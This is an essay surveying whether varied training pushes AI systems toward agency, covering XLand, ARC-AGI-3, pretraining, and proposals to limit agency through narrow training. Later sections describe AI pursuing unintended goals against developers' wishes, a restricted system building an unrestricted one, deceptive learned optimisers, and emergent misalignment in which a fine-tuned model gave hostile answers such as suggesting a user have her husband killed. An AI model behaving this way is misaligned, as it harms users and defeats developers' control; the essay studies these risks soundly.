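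In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate an enormous number of games, such as finding an object or hiding from another player. Each agent in the last stage of training trained on about 3.4 million tasks. The agents could make some progress on almost every newly generated task, but DeepMind again mainly tested how well they did without practice.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues combined XLand with meta-reinforcement learning to train the Adaptive Agent. They added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. The agent could see some rules but had to discover others by experiment. Training episodes had up to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each.

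The agent improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one hand-designed task, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the right combination or reached a dead end. In later trials, it collected the right objects more efficiently. It could also learn from watching another agent complete the first trial, although it had never trained with such demonstrations.

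Human players improved at about the same rate as the agent on 30 hand-designed tasks. Comparing their scores is less reliable, because the players reported a lag in the controls. People could also solve a few tasks that the agent could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Even billions of tasks can leave out an ability if the same generator produces them all.

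The researchers varied several parts of the training to find out what mattered.

| What they varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with more tasks, especially for the larger network |
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million weights in the main part of the network | Larger networks did better, especially with more trials |
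| Length of memory | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, especially with more trials |
| Choice of tasks | At random, or near the limit of the agent's ability | Much better with tasks near the limit |
| Trials per training episode | Up to 6 or up to 24 | Agents trained with up to 24 kept improving for longer |

These results support the claim that varied training makes agents more adaptable, but they do not fully isolate the effect of variety. The larger collection combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and the smaller one combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so the comparison cannot show whether the agent benefited more from the additional worlds or the additional games. In a separate test with two equally large collections, a larger network helped less when the collection was less complex.

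The different parts of training also depended on one another. A longer memory helped agents keep improving over many trials only if they had also trained with more trials. The largest network did worse than a much smaller one when both learned from scratch, and overtook it only after first imitating a smaller trained agent. Networks that could look back at individual past moments learned to adapt, but a simple recurrent network, which has to compress its experience into a running summary, did not.

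### Remembered tasks and general methods

An agent that does well on new tasks may have learned a general method, or it may be treating each new task as one from its training. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) distinguished these possibilities in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained networks to predict numbers from examples and varied the number of distinct tasks used in training. Each task had its own hidden weights for combining the inputs into an output, with some random noise added.

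A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose the output is w times the input, plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and training included only two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. In a new task, w is 0.4, and every example happens to have an input of 1 and an output of 0.4. A network that relies on remembered tasks allows only 1 and −1 as values of w and weights each by how well it fits the examples. A network with a general method allows any value of w but initially gives more weight to values near 0. If those initial weights follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the network's best estimate of w after n examples is 0.4n/(n + 0.25).

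| Examples seen | Estimate from remembered tasks | Estimate from general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

On a new task, more examples bring the general method closer to the correct answer. The network that relies on memory also adapts to the examples, but only by choosing among the tasks it was trained on, so more examples make it favour a wrong answer more strongly.

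Raventós and colleagues found a threshold on the order of ten thousand training tasks in their main experiments. Below it, the networks behaved as if only the training tasks were possible, and could not solve new ones. Above it, their predictions came close to those of the general method. This is surprising because relying on remembered tasks is the best possible strategy in training, and the networks could solve new tasks only by departing from it. With very many training tasks, though, the two strategies give similar predictions, so a network loses little by using the general one.

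In Dridi and Lehmann's model, learning became more useful to animals when there were too many stimuli to store an innate response to each. Likewise, a general method might be easier for a network to learn than a long list of tasks. However, the threshold in these experiments is not a general figure for how much variety an agent needs, because the tasks were all of one simple kind and the networks made predictions but took no actions.

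### Language models in generated environments

Developers now train language models to act as agents in large collections of generated environments. These models have already learned a great deal from text, so the training may bring out existing abilities as well as teach new ones.

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on its own attempts at ten groups of text-based tasks, including twenty questions and the code-breaking game Mastermind. All the tasks required the model to gather information before it could succeed. To test whether it had learned a general skill, they also left one group at a time out of training and tested the model on that group. The training still helped with most of the omitted groups, which suggests that the model had learned something about gathering information that did not depend on one game.

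The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes more than 1,800 generated environments and 85,000 task prompts, many of which required the model to use software tools. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model's scores on three separate tests of tool use. A version trained only on searching and programming did not improve on these tests. This is evidence that gains can carry over to unseen environments, and that the choice of environments matters. But the generated tasks were more like the tests than searching and programming were, which may explain part of the difference.

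In *Agent World Model* (2026), Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated everyday environments, such as online services, in which code and a database determined the result of each action. They report that training only in these environments carried over well to three outside tests. As in *Absolute Zero*, the code gave the agent consistent results to learn from.

Training on a variety of tasks is not always necessary for transfer. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by having it play a very simple form of poker against itself, and its scores on mathematics tests improved. The opponent changed as the model learned, which provided some variety even in a single game, but the result also suggests that the model already had reasoning skills that the training led it to use.

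### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple video games that test whether AI systems can adapt to something unfamiliar. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and offers a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

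Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could complete on their first encounter. Models score higher when they use fewer actions. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100 actions, it gets 1%. Trying actions at random therefore earns very little, but a model can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points.

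When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how scores rose on the private games used to compare models.

| Model | When | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%.

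The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software around the model for the higher score. Better memory explains the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, but not why it did so much better than earlier models on the standard set-up. Much as in the Adaptive Agent, the weights let the model learn from experience, which the memory stores.

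OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar changes to memory tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

The models also seem to learn how the games work. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them and plan. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. More reasoning also made the test cheaper to run, because planning took more computation at each step but reduced the number of steps. On the standard set-up, the model's run at medium effort cost about $48,000 and scored 38.6%, while its run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7%.

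In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a smaller system whose learning is easier to follow. The agent uses short series of actions to test its guesses about a game. It records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any programs it can reuse. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition without training any weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices working together.

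### Whether ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability

A model could do well on unfamiliar games because it has learned to adapt, or because its training included many similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the second explanation applies to some results on its earlier tests, in which models had to find the rule behind pairs of coloured grids. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 received a grid of numbers and correctly identified which colour each number stood for, although the prompt did not include this information. Its training had probably included many of these puzzles. A developer could generate millions more and cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a model would need to adapt very little.

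The foundation therefore made the private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately different from the public ones. It also found that instructions tailored to a few games may not help with others. One set of tailored software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it.

For the same reason, scores on the public games are weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on them by having existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. They did not change the models' weights, so the result shows how much explicit world models can help. However, they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total.

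The scores on private games show that the best models can now work out new games about as efficiently as people can, but not how much of this ability came from varied training. Successive models differed in size, data and methods as well as in training tasks, and nobody has published a comparison in which only the variety of tasks changed. The Adaptive Agent is less capable, but it provides better evidence about the effect of task variety because its developers controlled the training.

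### Given goals and goals of one's own

The Adaptive Agent receives a description of its goal at every step and earns reward only when it achieves that goal. Its training made it flexible in how it achieves goals that its developers chose. For example, it may be given the goal of making a purple cube and have to discover how to make one.

ARC-AGI-3 seems to require more, because the model has to discover what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this "goal-setting" and describes it as identifying desirable states without explicit instructions. But the standard prompt tells the model, "Your goal is to win," so the model is working out the details of a goal it was given, like a person told to win an unfamiliar board game. This still takes considerable agency, if it doesn't matter where the goal came from.

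In *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) set a stricter standard for agency, which requires a system to have its own goals. They describe several steps toward this, in which a system might first pursue goals set by people, in environments that nobody specified in advance. It might then choose among several given goals according to circumstances, develop new goals, and finally resolve conflicts between its motives by changing its goals. The Adaptive Agent and the models that play ARC-AGI-3 show that they can pursue set goals in new environments. Neither experiment tests whether a system develops new goals or gives up old ones.

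To test for such goals, researchers could put the same model into many different games without the instruction to win and without any reward. If the model kept producing the same kind of result, and found new ways to do so when researchers blocked the old ones, this would be evidence of a goal that did not come from the current task. The goal could still have come from training, since a model rewarded for winning thousands of games might try to win without being told to.

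Training can also give an agent a goal that nobody intended, as it did with the CoinRun agents. The goal is the agent's own in the sense that it guides what the agent does, even against its developers' wishes. But the agent did not choose the goal, and achieving it does nothing to keep the agent running. Gomila and Müller think a system can have its own goals only if it has internal motivation and a sense of what is valuable for itself. In animals, they trace both to the need to keep the body's condition within safe limits.

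Adding more tasks does not create a need for agents to maintain themselves. Taylor suggests that a developer could create one by building decay into a simulated world, so that digital organisms have to maintain and repair themselves. He considers it an open question how important self-maintenance is for evolution that keeps producing new forms.

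## Does predicting varied text count as a complex environment?

Before a language model plays games or repairs programs, it goes through pretraining, in which it only predicts the next token of existing text. That text is far more varied than the tasks in XLand or the games in ARC-AGI-3. Pretraining alone should push a network toward agency if variety is all that matters, but whether it does depends on what kind of environment text is.

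### Dewey's conditions

Dewey's two conditions are that hidden circumstances vary and matter, and that stable links connect them to something observable. Much of what determines the next word of a document lies outside the text, such as who is writing, what that person believes or how a football match ended. These circumstances vary from one document to the next, and words are fairly stable cues to them. A page that contains the word "colour", for instance, probably does not have an American author.

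It is less clear that these circumstances matter to the network, because it has no body to keep alive and bad predictions do not harm it. But the prediction penalty determines which features of the network persist, much as survival and reproduction determine which traits persist in animals. If the penalty can stand in for lost fitness, text meets both conditions.

A network in pretraining cannot act to change its situation as an animal can, and the two conditions do not cover this difference. A jellyfish that flees may not change where the predator is, but it changes what happens to itself. On Dewey's account, inquiry ends with a change to the situation. Text can therefore be a very complex environment to learn about, even though it gives the network nothing to act on.

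### Authors with beliefs and goals

A network can predict text better if it infers something about the writer. Suppose half the writers in a collection of health articles favour coffee, half oppose it, and each writer's remarks fit their view 90% of the time. A network that doesn't use the writer's view can do no better than giving "good" and "bad" a probability of 0.5 each, for an average penalty of 0.69. If it infers the view from earlier sentences, it can give the fitting word a probability of 0.9, which lowers the average penalty to about 0.33.

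Andreas (2022) tested this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it which type of author had written each one. Halfway through a new article, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network with the average activations for one type, it produced statements typical of that type 89% of the time.

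Andreas also reviews experiments with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another experiment, researchers edited a model's representations so that a beaker was represented as empty. After the edit, the model never generated instructions to pour that beaker out.

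Models can also use information about a writer's goals. On test questions that people often answer wrongly online, a prompt describing a careful professor who wanted to tell the truth raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt containing conspiracy theories reduced it to less than 20%.

Andreas does not conclude that the encyclopedia network is an agent. The network can imitate any of the authors and has no consistent view of its own, so its articles contradict one another.

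### Keeping track of uncertainty

The same text could often have come from several different hidden circumstances, so a network predicting what comes next has to allow for more than one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), using simple processes with hidden states. One example repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then a random choice of 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can infer that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the process is about to produce its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Both observers should consider 0 and 1 equally likely as the next digit, but they should have different expectations for the digits after that.

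Shai and colleagues define a belief state as the probabilities an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of a process. They trained a network on a process with 36 belief states, many of which led to the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Training to predict the next token had therefore led the network to keep information that would only become useful later.

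Large language models can do something similar with processes that are new to them and appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Simple probes recovered the belief states from the models' activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a belief state with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using this information. However, the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well.

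Ordinary text has many hidden influences at once. To approximate it more closely, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small network on the documents. A probe of this network identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the steering worked and 12.5% for guessing.

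A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, identified the direction almost as often on the same documents. Much of the first network's success therefore came from recognising each direction by its effect on the text. But only the first network represented the eight directions in a way that fitted the order of the ring better than any other order.

### Learning to experiment by watching

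A network that only observes can learn that two things occur together, but it may not be able to tell whether one causes the other. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a network could still learn how to experiment by training on records of someone else's experiments.

Their main task had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the results, then used them to maximize a chosen variable. The network learned only by predicting the expert's actions, and its own outputs had no effect during training.

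In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new episodes where changing D was the best way to increase E. The network carried out the experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than did simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with E.

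This success depended on several conditions:

- **The records contained experiments.** Lampinen and colleagues compare them to a scientific paper, which still contains experimental results when someone else reads it.
- **The network could act when tested.** Networks did much worse if the researchers removed the experimental phase or replaced it with observation alone.
- **The training was varied.** The records covered 1,277 arrangements of links. With 428, the network generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly on new arrangements.
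- **Harder tasks needed explanations.** In one task, the network had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It learned much better if it also had to predict explanations of the results.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They gave it four written examples of the task with colours, shapes and textures, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could then experiment and identify when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also did better when the expert in the examples always tested every feature. It did much worse when the expert stopped after finding the right feature and texture was the one that never determined the reward in the examples.

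These results show that a network can learn a strategy for acting without acting itself, but not that text prediction usually teaches one. The expert's experiments were nearly ideal, whereas people's written accounts often leave out failures. Lampinen and colleagues expect that further training in which a model acts for itself would produce more robust strategies, but they did not test this.

### When watching fails

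Animal experiments suggest that acting in an environment has an advantage over only observing it. For *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws when approaching a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The kittens in the carriage did neither until they had moved about freely in the light.

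Georg Ostrovski and colleagues did something similar with neural networks in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One network played Atari games while a second network with the same design learned passively from the same experience. When the passive network had to play, it often did far worse than the active one. A network that overestimates the value of a move can correct the error by making that move and learning from the result, but the passive network can do so only if the active network makes the move.

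The passive network had to learn the value of actions from another network's imperfect play, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' networks copied an expert. Passive learning may therefore work well if the data already show what to do, but badly if the learner has to discover its own mistakes.

### Modelling agents and being one

Butlin (2022) gives a philosophical argument in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that pretrained language models are not agents. On this account, an agent has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to. A program that learns an Atari game by reinforcement learning qualifies, because it can learn to make a move that earns nothing now but makes a high score possible later. An image classifier does not qualify, because its answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

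Butlin groups pretrained language models with the classifier. If someone asks when the next train leaves but doesn't name a station, a pretrained model may ask which station, because people often do so in similar conversations. But its training never rewarded it for getting an answer that made a better reply possible.

Butlin argues that even a predictor that copied an agent perfectly would not be an agent, because it would have learned only from examples and not from the consequences of its actions. The networks that learned to experiment are a harder case. They also learned from examples, but no example contained the link from D to E that they later used. They changed D because of the results of their own experiments.

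Butlin seems more open to such cases in later work. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's 2024 paper treats a pretrained chatbot as a borderline case, depending on how systematically it can learn from its prompt.

Other philosophers set requirements that a language model could fail to meet even if further training made it very good at pursuing tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own goals and is only partly the source of its interactions. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Generating meaning* that living organisms have to control how their actions affect their own sensations to survive.

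On the other side, Grzankowski (2024) argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that describing language models only by their training task underestimates them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini go further in the work the slides discuss. They argue that, on most leading theories of mind, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires when software gives them memory, goals and a way to act. Butlin agrees that many such systems are agents but doubts that they have desires, partly because designers usually fix their goals.

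Their shared example is a simulated town with 25 characters. At each step, software prompts a language model with a character's goals and relevant memories, then carries out the action the model outputs. One character, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. However, the model was a version of ChatGPT, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the example does not show what pretraining alone can do.

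Some of this disagreement is about words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that whether "agent" is the right term depends largely on how demanding one's notion of agency is. But even an undemanding notion requires behaviour to control, and pretraining provides none.

### The stages of training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The table separates these stages by whether the model's outputs affect what it receives next during training.

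| Stage | What training favours | Do outputs affect later inputs? | What kind of environment is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting existing text | No | Complex for prediction; can teach a model about agents, but does not train it to control anything |
| Imitating demonstrations | Predicting an expert's answers or actions | No | Can teach strategies for acting, but does not select them by their results for the model |
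| Reinforcement learning on single answers | Answers that score well as a whole | Yes, within each answer | Favours a limited form of agency |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools | Completing tasks | Yes, within answers and through the tools | Complex for action as well as prediction; favours agency |

Even reinforcement learning on single answers differs from pretraining, because the model can learn to write an early step that makes a correct answer more likely. But if each training episode ends with the model's answer, the model isn't rewarded for anything it would learn from the user's reply to a question. According to the slides, Butlin's 2024 paper makes a similar qualification about chatbots trained on people's ratings.

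Tools let a model affect more than its own text. A model repairing a program can run it, read the error message and decide what to change. Running the program may not fix anything, but training can favour running it because the error message leads to a repair. The model's choices determine which states it encounters, as a thrush's choice of food determines which stones matter to it.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

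Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, using compass points in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives results for the text versions of both tasks after the rules changed.

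| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (tasks solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Imitation made the model worse at following a changed rule, while reinforcement learning made it better. This need not conflict with the success of the passive networks that learned to experiment, because those networks trained on many arrangements of links, whereas each task here used only one rule in training. Imitation was still useful at the start, because without it the model did not follow instructions well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

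The gains can also carry over to unfamiliar tasks, as they did for the models trained in generated environments. But better performance doesn't establish that a model has learned anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt at each problem, but that the original models solved more of the problems when both were given a large number of attempts.

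For example, a pretrained model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the chance per attempt to 60% on that problem but reduce it to zero on another. The model would then be much more reliable on the first problem but solve fewer problems overall. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

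Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *ProRL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. How much reinforcement learning adds may therefore depend on how long the training lasts and how varied the tasks are.

Reinforcement learning can change why a model behaves as it does, even when it adds no new abilities. Similarly, a rat can press a lever before it gets food for doing so, and the food lets it learn when pressing is worthwhile.

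## Restricting training environments to limit agency

If varied training pushes AI systems toward agency, developers might limit agency by making training less varied. A company could train one system to fold proteins and another to translate contracts, instead of training a single system to do both and much else besides. Researchers who fear that a very capable agent would pursue goals its developers did not intend have proposed several versions of this idea. It depends on three premises:

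1. A system needs varied training to develop broad agency, meaning agency in many kinds of situation.
2. Developers can control how much variety a system learns from.
3. Systems with restricted training would still be useful enough to build.

The proposal could succeed even if variety alone does not produce agency, but it would fail if broad agency could develop without much variety.

### Why variety might favour search

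Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued for the first premise in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well against a goal it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training is a search for good weights, and it may produce a network that also searches.

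Their model divides the work between training and the network. Training has a total effort P to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of this effort on building a network that can do x units of searching for itself. It then spreads the remaining effort over all N situations, while the network can use its full x in whichever situation it meets. The effort that goes into each situation is therefore

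(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100, and building a network that can do 10 units of searching takes 40.

| Number of situations | Effort per situation without a searching network | Effort per situation with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 5 | 13 |

With these numbers, a searching network is better once there are more than four situations. The reasoning resembles Dridi and Lehmann's, in which a free memory slot becomes more useful as the number of stimuli grows. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, whose simple policies evolution had to tune directly, with animals, whose nervous systems let them work out what to do. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions are questionable. For instance, real situations usually have something in common, so one fixed rule can often serve several.

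Hubinger and colleagues suggest that highly restricted training tasks might make learned optimisers less likely, but they also explain how a learned optimiser could arise from a single task. A list of every turn in a long maze may take more information to store than a procedure for finding a path through any maze. If training favours compact solutions, it might produce the general procedure even though the network is trained on only one maze.

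The Sokoban agents give some support to this doubt, since they learned to plan from a single game, though one with many levels. But their plans were only about Sokoban. Restricted training may be more effective at limiting what an agent can plan about than at preventing it from planning.

### What each proposal restricts

Hubinger and colleagues also thought that tasks involving people might make learned optimisers more likely. A network that predicts people has to reason about how they pursue goals, and it might use the same computations to pursue goals of its own.

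Evan Hubinger developed this concern into a proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its network to check that it was not considering anything else. A system without detailed knowledge of people should be less able to deceive them. Hubinger acknowledges that the restriction might fail, because a system that considered only technical problems could still build another system that was not limited to them.

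In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent and described systems that provide services by performing tasks. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as delivering bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service would finish when it returned the translation.

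Hubinger and colleagues mention collections of services as a way to keep each system's training narrow while the collection as a whole can do everything a general system could. But the definition of a service limits what it does more than what it is trained on. A translation service, for example, might need to learn from text on every subject. If a trained network selects the service for each request, that network also has to handle the full variety of requests, so the argument about search applies to it.

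In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of AI. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent and learn about almost everything, but would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

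One part of the Scientist AI would produce theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If asked whether a drug would reduce a fever, it would consider several theories of how the drug works, give more weight to those that were simple and fitted the evidence, and report a probability. It could learn how deceptive agents behave without becoming one. This is compatible with Butlin's view that a system trained only to predict is not an agent.

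| Proposal | Restriction on training data or tasks | Restriction on objective or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Task restriction | Each system trains on a narrow range of tasks | None required |
| STEM AI | Technical problems only | None required, though developers inspect the network |
| AI services | Often narrow, but can be broad | Each service has a bounded task, with limited time and resources |
| Scientist AI | None; broad data is an advantage | No goals, and no outputs except probabilities |

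Only the first two proposals depend mainly on the premise that broad agency needs varied training. The Scientist AI would even make training more varied, because Bengio and colleagues want to use its theories to generate examples of rare and dangerous situations.

Restricting the objective also has weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having software carry out the answers. A prediction can also change what it predicts, as when a forecast affects an election. To avoid this, they suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which its predictions have no effect.

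### Does narrower data produce a narrower system?

The clearest evidence that developers can control what a system learns comes from removing a topic from the data before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by excluding any that contained at least two terms from a list. In the last stage of training, a weaker filter used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the stronger filter would have removed.

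The researchers had to remove shortcuts from their test of the models' knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original version. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and used a second test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On this second test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

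The filtered models still knew little about the topic after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could answer questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool might recover much of what the filter had removed.

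O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works equally well for every kind of behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies that require no such knowledge. Agency seems closer to a general tendency. People pursue goals in novels, recipes and bug reports, so removing every example of agency would leave little text to train on.

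Skills may also be harder to remove than facts. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, while trying to preserve general programming skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of a test in which models exploited real software flaws:

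| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Exploiting a flaw draws on many of the same skills as finding and repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. The starting point may also matter. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which could already do some hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before their models had learned anything.

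### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model began to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before. In one answer, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could have him killed. After fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers about 50% of the time.

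Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. This would fit Andreas's finding that networks infer what kind of author wrote a text. The model may have learned to write like someone who harms people, and then written that way on other subjects too.

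Several later studies reproduced the effect but disagreed about what it means:

- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made four models less aligned, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family.
- *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been through pretraining.
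- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.
- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, but that researchers still dispute its cause. The measured rate also depends on who or what judges the answers.

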